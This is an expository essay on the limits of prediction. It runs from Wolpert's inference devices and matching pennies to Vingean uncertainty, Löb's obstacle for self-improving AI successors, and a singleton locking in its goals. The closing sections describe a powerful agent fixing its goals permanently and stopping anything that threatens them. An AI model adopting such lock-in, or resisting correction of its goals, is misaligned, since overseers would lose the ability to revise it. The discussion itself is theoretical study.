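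The robot could look again, but this would only produce a new pair of states with the same problem. The proof requires only that the rest of the world could be different while the observer stayed exactly as it is. *Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* (2008) explains the classical case by saying that the observer has fewer degrees of freedom (independent ways to vary) than the whole system.

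Breuer's argument resembles the earlier one that a small memory has too few states to record a larger world. The earlier argument fails if the memory is infinite, but Breuer's still works. However, it doesn't show that the robot is wrong about the coin. If coins rarely turn over by themselves, the robot's belief will nearly always be correct.

The gap is more specific in quantum mechanics. Entangled systems have correlations that nobody can describe by giving each system its own state. Breuer showed that an observer can't measure such correlations between itself and something outside it. *Subjective decoherence in quantum measurements* (Breuer, 1996) adds that a measuring apparatus might systematically mistake the joint state of itself and what it measures for one without quantum interference. *Quantum measurements, Information, and Dual States Representations* objects that an observer can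 examine individual events as well as overall statistics, and might detect the difference that way. Even if Breuer is right, this gap concerns the observer's own entanglement, which an observer outside the system could in principle measure.

### How large the gaps are

Wolpert's theorems don't apply to the laws of nature, because he considers only quantities that differ between possible histories, and the laws are the same in all of them. The theorems do apply to what a knower could work out by using those laws. So if a theory of everything means a complete set of laws, Live Science's *Why There Can't Be a Theory of Everything* is mistaken in taking his work to mean that physicists should give up looking for one and settle for a theory of "almost everything".

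One of the devices Wolpert constructs can infer almost everything that varies, missing only its own answer. With 20 possible histories, for example, there are 524,287 different yes-or-no quantities that vary, counting a quantity and its opposite as one, and the device can infer 524,286 of them.

The device answers yes in only one history, and each of its setups occurs in only one history. For almost any question, it can therefore use a setup that occurs only where the right answer is no. This is far from near-omniscience, but it meets Wolpert's definition, so without further assumptions his first theorem can't guarantee that a device misses more than one yes-or-no quantity. He does prove that the minimum rises, though only to three, if another device with independent setups and different answers can infer the first device's answers.

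By a different calculation, the gaps look enormous. Suppose there are 100 histories, and a device has ten setups that each occur in ten of them. To infer a yes-or-no quantity, the device needs one setup where its answers match the quantity in all ten histories, and another where they are the opposite in all ten. For a quantity chosen at random, the chance that a particular pair of setups meets these conditions is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. There are 90 possible pairs, so the device can infer fewer than one quantity in 11,000. A real device has far fewer setups than there are possible histories, so by this count it could infer almost none of these quantities.

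Neither calculation settles whether near-complete knowledge is possible. Nearly all the quantities in the second one are arbitrary lists of histories that match no question anyone would ask. As with truths in general, the share that a device knows depends on which questions count and how much each one matters. Wolpert says of his limits that "often they are not relevant", because people usually want a device to answer a particular set of questions. He also proves that for any single quantity, some possible device can infer it, as long as there are more than two histories. So his theorems show that every device must fail to answer some question, but they don't identify one that no device can answer.

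*A Formalizable Proof of the No-Supervenience Theorem* (2023) later draws a much more sweeping conclusion. It applies Wolpert's devices to physical theories of consciousness and argues that a machine capable of certain reasoning can prove that all its knowledge could be wrong. Even if that is right, nearly all of the machine's knowledge may still be correct, just as someone who can't rule out that they are dreaming may still know the way home.

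An unanswerable question can be important if someone connects an important event to the machine's answer. Suppose a machine must predict at eleven o'clock whether a power station will still be running just after noon. An engineer has wired the station to do the opposite of what the machine predicts then, like Ismael's box with two lights. The machine can't answer correctly, although thousands of homes may depend on the station. But the engineer could remove the wire, or a second machine with no connection to the station could make the forecast. Even the first machine could answer correctly at five past eleven, because it could then take its eleven o'clock answer into account.

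## How advanced agents make their own future uncertain

In the last example, the power station was unpredictable only because an engineer had wired it to do the opposite of what the machine predicted. If such wiring were rare, it would matter little to a civilisation trying to predict its future. But an agent creates a similar connection whenever it acts on its conclusions, and a more powerful agent can connect more of the world to its decisions.

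Astronomers can predict that, if everyone leaves the Moon alone, it will look much the same in 10,000 years, with a few new craters. If a civilisation could mine the Moon or take it apart, astronomy wouldn't be enough to predict how it would look, because that would depend on what people wanted.

### The argument that power enlarges uncertainty

This suggests that greater ability could leave an agent less certain about its future:

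1. As agents become more powerful, more of the future depends on their choices and less on nature left to itself.
2. Their choices are harder to foresee than nature.
3. Better forecasting doesn't make up for the difference.
4. Therefore, as agents become more powerful, more of the future is uncertain.

The claim that power makes more of the future depend on choices is empirical, though it is close to a definition of power. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties*, for example, describes advanced AI systems partly as ones that can decide events on the largest scale. The claim that choices are harder to foresee is partly logical, because the arguments about contrary agents and inference devices show that some forecasts of choices must fail. How often such forecasts fail in practice and whether better forecasting can compensate are empirical questions.

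Suppose a civilisation draws up a fixed list of questions about the next century. At first, 10% of the answers depend on choices and 90% on nature. Forecasters get 60% of the questions about choices wrong and 30% of those about nature, so they are wrong about 33% of the list. Later the civilisation is so powerful that 90% of the answers depend on choices, and forecasters get only 5% of the questions about nature wrong. If they still get 60% of the questions about choices wrong, they are wrong about 54.5% of the list. To do better than at the start, they would have to get fewer than about 36% of the questions about choices wrong. Perfect physics would lower the total only to 54%, because just a tenth of the answers depend on nature.

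Some people suspect that self-reference limits an advanced agent's foresight well before physical limits on memory and computing do. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) argues that a superintelligence would be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful. It lists limits such as the speed of light, imprecise measurements and experiments that have to run in real time. It discusses self-reference in its account of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent.

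AIXI considers every environment that a computer could simulate, gives simpler ones more weight, and revises the weights as it observes more. Averaged over those environments, its predictions make the fewest possible mistakes. But no computer could run AIXI exactly, so it can't consider an environment that contains itself or an equal. Genewein and colleagues report that a 2025 extension of the theory fixes this by allowing environments that contain other such agents. An agent that can consider an equal may still be unable to predict it.

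### Rivals

Ruth and Omar each hide a coin under one hand, with heads or tails facing up, and then reveal them together. Ruth wins if the coins match, and Omar wins if they don't. Game theorists call this matching pennies.

If Ruth's reasoning led her to choose heads, Omar could follow the same reasoning and choose tails. Ruth would foresee this and choose tails too, so Omar would choose heads, and so on. Let *p* be the probability that Omar chooses heads. Ruth wins with probability *p* if she chooses heads and 1 − *p* if she chooses tails. If *p* is above one half, she should always choose heads, but then Omar should always choose tails, which would make *p* zero. If *p* is below one half, she should always choose tails, but then Omar should always choose heads, which would make *p* one. The only stable value of *p* is therefore one half, and by the same reasoning Ruth should also choose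 heads half the time. So each player can know everything about the other's reasoning and still win only half the time.

The contrary agent in the earlier examples also ended up tossing a coin, but it did so to defy its forecaster, whereas Omar only wants to win. More computing power wouldn't help either player, so self-reference limits foresight in this game long before physics does. Weather forecasters, by contrast, are limited first by their measurements.

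The result assumes that neither player can see how the other randomises. If Omar decided by tossing a coin in front of Ruth's instruments, she might be able to predict the toss and win every time. A much more capable agent could therefore often predict a weaker rival, but not an equal that hid its coin tosses well.

Rivalry doesn't always make both choices equally likely. Suppose the loser pays the winner £3 if both coins show heads and £1 otherwise. Each player should then choose heads a third of the time, so an observer who always predicts tails for Ruth will be right two-thirds of the time.

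In other games, players who understand each other's reasoning can make definite predictions that are correct. *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium* (Fourny, Reiche and Dupuy, 2015) covers finite games in which players take turns, see every earlier move, and are never indifferent between two outcomes. In one example, Peter can either trade with Mary or walk away, which leaves both with nothing. If he trades, Mary can keep the bargain, which gives each of them 1, or cheat, which gives her 2 and costs him 1.

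On the usual analysis, Mary would cheat because 2 is more than 1. Peter foresees this and walks away, so both get nothing. Fourny and colleagues suppose instead that Mary takes Peter's foresight into account. If she were going to cheat, he would have known and walked away, and she would never have had the chance. She therefore keeps the bargain, as Peter predicted. Fourny and colleagues prove that every game of this kind has exactly one outcome consistent with everyone foreseeing it, which they call the perfect prediction equilibrium. No other outcome is better for both players.

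So agents of equal ability can be predictable to one another. Wolpert's theorem about pairs of devices doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that the two devices can be set up independently, whereas Peter's move depends on what Mary will do. But the result depends on how Mary reasons. Once Peter has traded, she could still take the 2, and an agent that regarded his move as settled would take it.

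The result doesn't apply to matching pennies, because the players can't see each other's moves and Ruth doesn't care whether she wins with heads or tails. How much uncertainty rivals create about the future therefore depends on what they are doing. Military opponents often gain from hiding their plans and randomising, while trading partners usually gain from being easy to predict.

### Successors

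An agent with no rivals could still make its future harder to foresee by building something more intelligent than itself. Arbital uses the example of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. If its programmers could have predicted every move, they could have played equally well by making those moves themselves. They couldn't, but they knew that Deep Blue would try to win. Vingean uncertainty is this combination of doubt about an agent's exact actions and confidence about what it will achieve.

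Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, gives a short proof that no person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. A person who could do so could make the same decisions and would be just as intelligent. But a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person.

At most, this shows that people can't predict every decision, but they might still predict nearly all of them. A beginner and a grandmaster, for example, will usually both spot a checkmate in one move. Arbital also makes an exception for very simple, closed domains. People can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, so a superintelligence couldn't play it better.

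Vingean uncertainty differs from uncertainty about something random. Arbital illustrates this with an observer who gives odds for each of Deep Blue's possible moves, and a second program, RandomBlue, that picks its moves at random using those odds. She gives the same odds for either program's next move, but she expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to play badly. A move she thought unlikely probably has a strength she missed if Deep Blue makes it, but is probably a blunder if RandomBlue does.

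Suppose Deep Blue makes 40 moves in a game, and the observer gives each a 30% chance just before it happens. She therefore gives the whole sequence a chance of roughly one in 10²¹, yet she may be almost certain who will win.

An agent that designs another agent, or rewrites its own program, has to approve the design without knowing exactly what the result will do. Even the most intelligent agent would face this problem when it built a more intelligent successor.

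Small doubts would add up over many generations. If the first agent is 99% sure that each successor will keep its maker's goals, and nobody repairs a failure, it should be only about 37% sure that the hundredth successor will still have the first agent's goals. To be 99% sure about the hundredth, it would need to be about 99.99% sure about each successor.

One way to get such confidence would be to demand proofs. Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove, from a set of axioms T, that an action is safe. It wants to build a faster successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms. It can't list the successor's future actions, but it knows that the successor will take an action only if T proves it safe. To conclude that the successor's actions will be safe, the agent needs to prove, for each possible action:

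If T proves that the action is safe, then the action is safe.

The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that T can prove a statement of this form only if it can already prove that the action is safe, even though the statement seems harmless to anyone who trusts T. The agent would therefore have to prove every possible action safe in advance, which would defeat the purpose of building a successor to do this work.

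Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves "if T proves S, then S is true", and add "S is false" to T as a new axiom. The enlarged theory can then prove that T doesn't prove S. But if T doesn't prove S, the enlarged theory is consistent, so it has proved its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, the enlarged theory must then be inconsistent. T therefore contradicts "S is false", so T proves S.

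Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, who described the obstacle for self-improving machines, looked for ways around it, such as giving the successor weaker axioms. An agent with the axioms T, plus an extra axiom that everything T proves is true, can approve a successor that has only T. But that successor can't approve another with the same axioms. An agent with a stack of 100 such extra axioms can approve about 100 generations, each with weaker axioms than the one before.

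In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues proposed a form of trust that doesn't require proof. Their method, logical induction, assigns probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. It works like a market in shares that pay £1 if a statement is true, and the share prices are the probabilities. The method sets prices so that no trader using a quickly computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. For example, for digits of pi too far along to calculate in time, the price of "this digit is a 7" settles near 10p.

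Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a reasoner of this kind comes to trust its later self. Roughly, if it assumes that it will later give a statement a probability of at least 90%, it gives the statement about that probability now, even without knowing what it will learn in the meantime. It can also handle a sentence that says, "The probability the reasoner gives this sentence today is below 50%." The probability it gives such a sentence gets ever closer to 50%, much as the contrary agent settled on a coin toss.

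The guarantees apply only in the long run, and the algorithm is far too slow for practical use. The guarantees also concern a reasoner's trust in its own later beliefs, and don't show that a new design will keep the old one's goals. An agent could therefore have good reason to expect its successors to have more accurate beliefs and still have little idea what they will decide.

### Strangers

An agent could in principle inspect a successor's design before switching it on, but it cannot inspect a civilisation it has never met. As Vinding points out, a mature civilisation could guess such strangers' technology from its own, but not their values. Similar inventions tend to appear in separate places, as farming, cities and writing did on Earth. But better computers help with almost any goal, so a civilisation could infer little about strangers' goals from the fact that they have good computers.

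Naudé (2022), in *The Future Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, lists an extraterrestrial AI in a "Dark Forest" universe as a possible threat to humanity. The name comes from a novel by Liu Cixin in which civilisations hide, or destroy others first, because none can be sure what the others intend.

Strangers might also arrive with little warning. If a fleet leaves a star 1,000 light-years away at 99% of the speed of light, light from its departure reaches Earth only about ten years before the fleet does. At half the speed of light, people on Earth would have 1,000 years to prepare.

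Vinding suggests that an older civilisation might study younger ones with unrecognised probes, and eventually stop them from matching its technology. If one civilisation studied a thousand others at our stage of development, and we knew only that we were one of the 1,001, our chance of being the one that sent the probes would be 1 in 1,001. This doesn't show that anyone sends such probes. If no other civilisations are within reach, they add to an agent's uncertainty only because it can't be sure whether they exist.

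People could understand some things about even strangers with unknown goals. Arbital points out that if people found superconducting cables in a giant alien machine, they could guess that the cables carried power efficiently, even if they didn't know what the power was for.

### What people can still predict

The economist Robin Hanson and Ramez Naam, whom Vinding quotes, reject the idea that people could never understand much more advanced minds. Hanson is replying to the claim that such minds would be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish. He thinks goldfish don't understand people mainly because they can't understand anything abstract. Since people can understand abstract ideas and already have sciences of the mind, they should be able to understand a good deal about more capable minds.

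Naam argues that people understand the future better as science advances. He thinks people today can say more about what might happen in ten million years than humans before complex symbolic thought could have said about the next few tens of thousands of years. For example, game theory and evolutionary theory suggest that patterns of information inside a computer the size of a solar system would compete for its resources, and that some would be parasites.

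An agent can know what might happen without knowing what will. Early humans made similar hand axes for more than a million years, so a toolmaker then could have described the tools of a thousand years later fairly accurately by assuming that nothing would change. Nobody today can do the same for the tools of 3026, even though we know vastly more about the world. This is some evidence that greater power has made the future less predictable.

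When people agree on a goal and can achieve it, however, their choices can make the future easier to predict than nature did, so choices are not always less predictable than nature. For most of history, about half of all children died before they grew up, so parents had little idea whether a newborn would survive. Today about 96% of children worldwide survive. Doctors achieved this without being able to forecast which infections a child would meet.

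Bostrom's reply to Vinge, which Yampolskiy quotes, relies partly on agents' power to get what they want. He expected a superintelligence to spread through space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several agents competed, people could use economics to predict some of their behavior. He also thought people might predict much more by working out what values the creators of the first superintelligence would have, since it could reshape the world to fit those values. That might leave only a fairly small number of possible futures, one for each plausible set of values.

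This seems right about the value of knowing an agent's goals, but a forecaster would still have to know which values would prevail and whether a long line of successors would keep them. Broad forecasts also leave out a lot, since two civilisations might expand at the same speed but fill their territory with completely different things.

The physicist Michael Nielsen suggests starting with what physics rules out. For example, no agent, however intelligent, could turn lead into gold by ordinary chemistry. People can also sometimes predict large-scale patterns when they can't predict the details. The physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld studied cellular automata, grids of cells that change according to simple rules. For some of these grids, running every step seems to be the quickest way to find the exact later pattern. Yet Israeli and Goldenfeld found simpler rules that correctly describe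 such grids on a larger scale.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suspect that even broad predictions about very intelligent agents may be impossible. They argue that a useful method for predicting whether an agent's actions would be safe must be simpler than the agent. But a sufficiently intelligent agent could use the method on itself and learn what it would decide before deliberating. They think no intelligent agent can do that with certainty, so no such method can exist.

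Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum admit that they can't derive this limit on self-prediction from first principles, and it seems too strong. Someone with a severe peanut allergy can know before she opens a menu that she won't order the peanut curry, and still have to deliberate about everything else. They give a good reply to a related argument, which starts from the fact that no program can check every possible program for safety. Engineers build reliable calculators even though no program can tell, for every possible program, whether it will behave like a calculator.

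### Making the future predictable by controlling it

An agent powerful enough to have no rivals might be able to make itself and its surroundings predictable on purpose. Bostrom calls a single decision-maker at the highest level of power a singleton. A singleton would have no opponent who could gain by predicting its moves, as players do in the game of matching pennies. It could fix its goals permanently and stop anything that threatened them, which is often called lock-in.

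Preserving a record of the goals would be fairly easy because, as Genewein and colleagues note, computers can copy programs and memories exactly. Suppose the singleton keeps three copies of its goals, compares them at the end of each year, and repairs any copy that differs from the other two. If each copy has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of damage in a year, the chance that at least two are damaged in the same year is about three in a million. The singleton could reduce the risk further by keeping more copies or checking them more often.

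New discoveries would be a bigger problem. A government in 1850 might have committed itself permanently to protecting its people from miasma, the bad air that many doctors blamed for cholera. Researchers later found that cholera spreads through contaminated water, but a government that couldn't revise its goal would have had no reason to disinfect water that smelled clean. The goal "prevent disease" would have survived the discovery, but nobody in 1850 could have used it to predict that cities would chlorinate their drinking water. Forecasters can predict more from a specific goal, but a new discovery is more likely to show that the goal is misguided.

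The singleton could avoid such surprises by giving up research. According to Genewein and colleagues, AIXI similarly explores only while it expects to gain from it, and stops once it is certain enough. A singleton with a modest goal might reach that point early. It could then know what would happen in its territory far into the future, mainly because it would allow nothing new to happen there. It would also remain ignorant of any laws or mathematics that its goal gave it no reason to study.

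Alternatively, it could keep making discoveries but commit to only a few rules. It might decide never to destroy an inhabited planet, whatever it learned, and leave everything else open. If it could trust itself and its successors to keep the rule, it would know something important about its future, but little else. Like the machine that planned its actions a century ahead, though, it would have to keep the rule even if a discovery convinced it that the rule was wrong, or else give up the forecast.

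A singleton that gave up research would also be badly prepared for strangers from outside its territory. If its technology was already close to the physical limits, it might be able to match their weapons, but it would still have to find out what they wanted. If their fleet set out from 1,000 light-years away at 99% of the speed of light, the singleton would have only about ten years between seeing it leave and its arrival.
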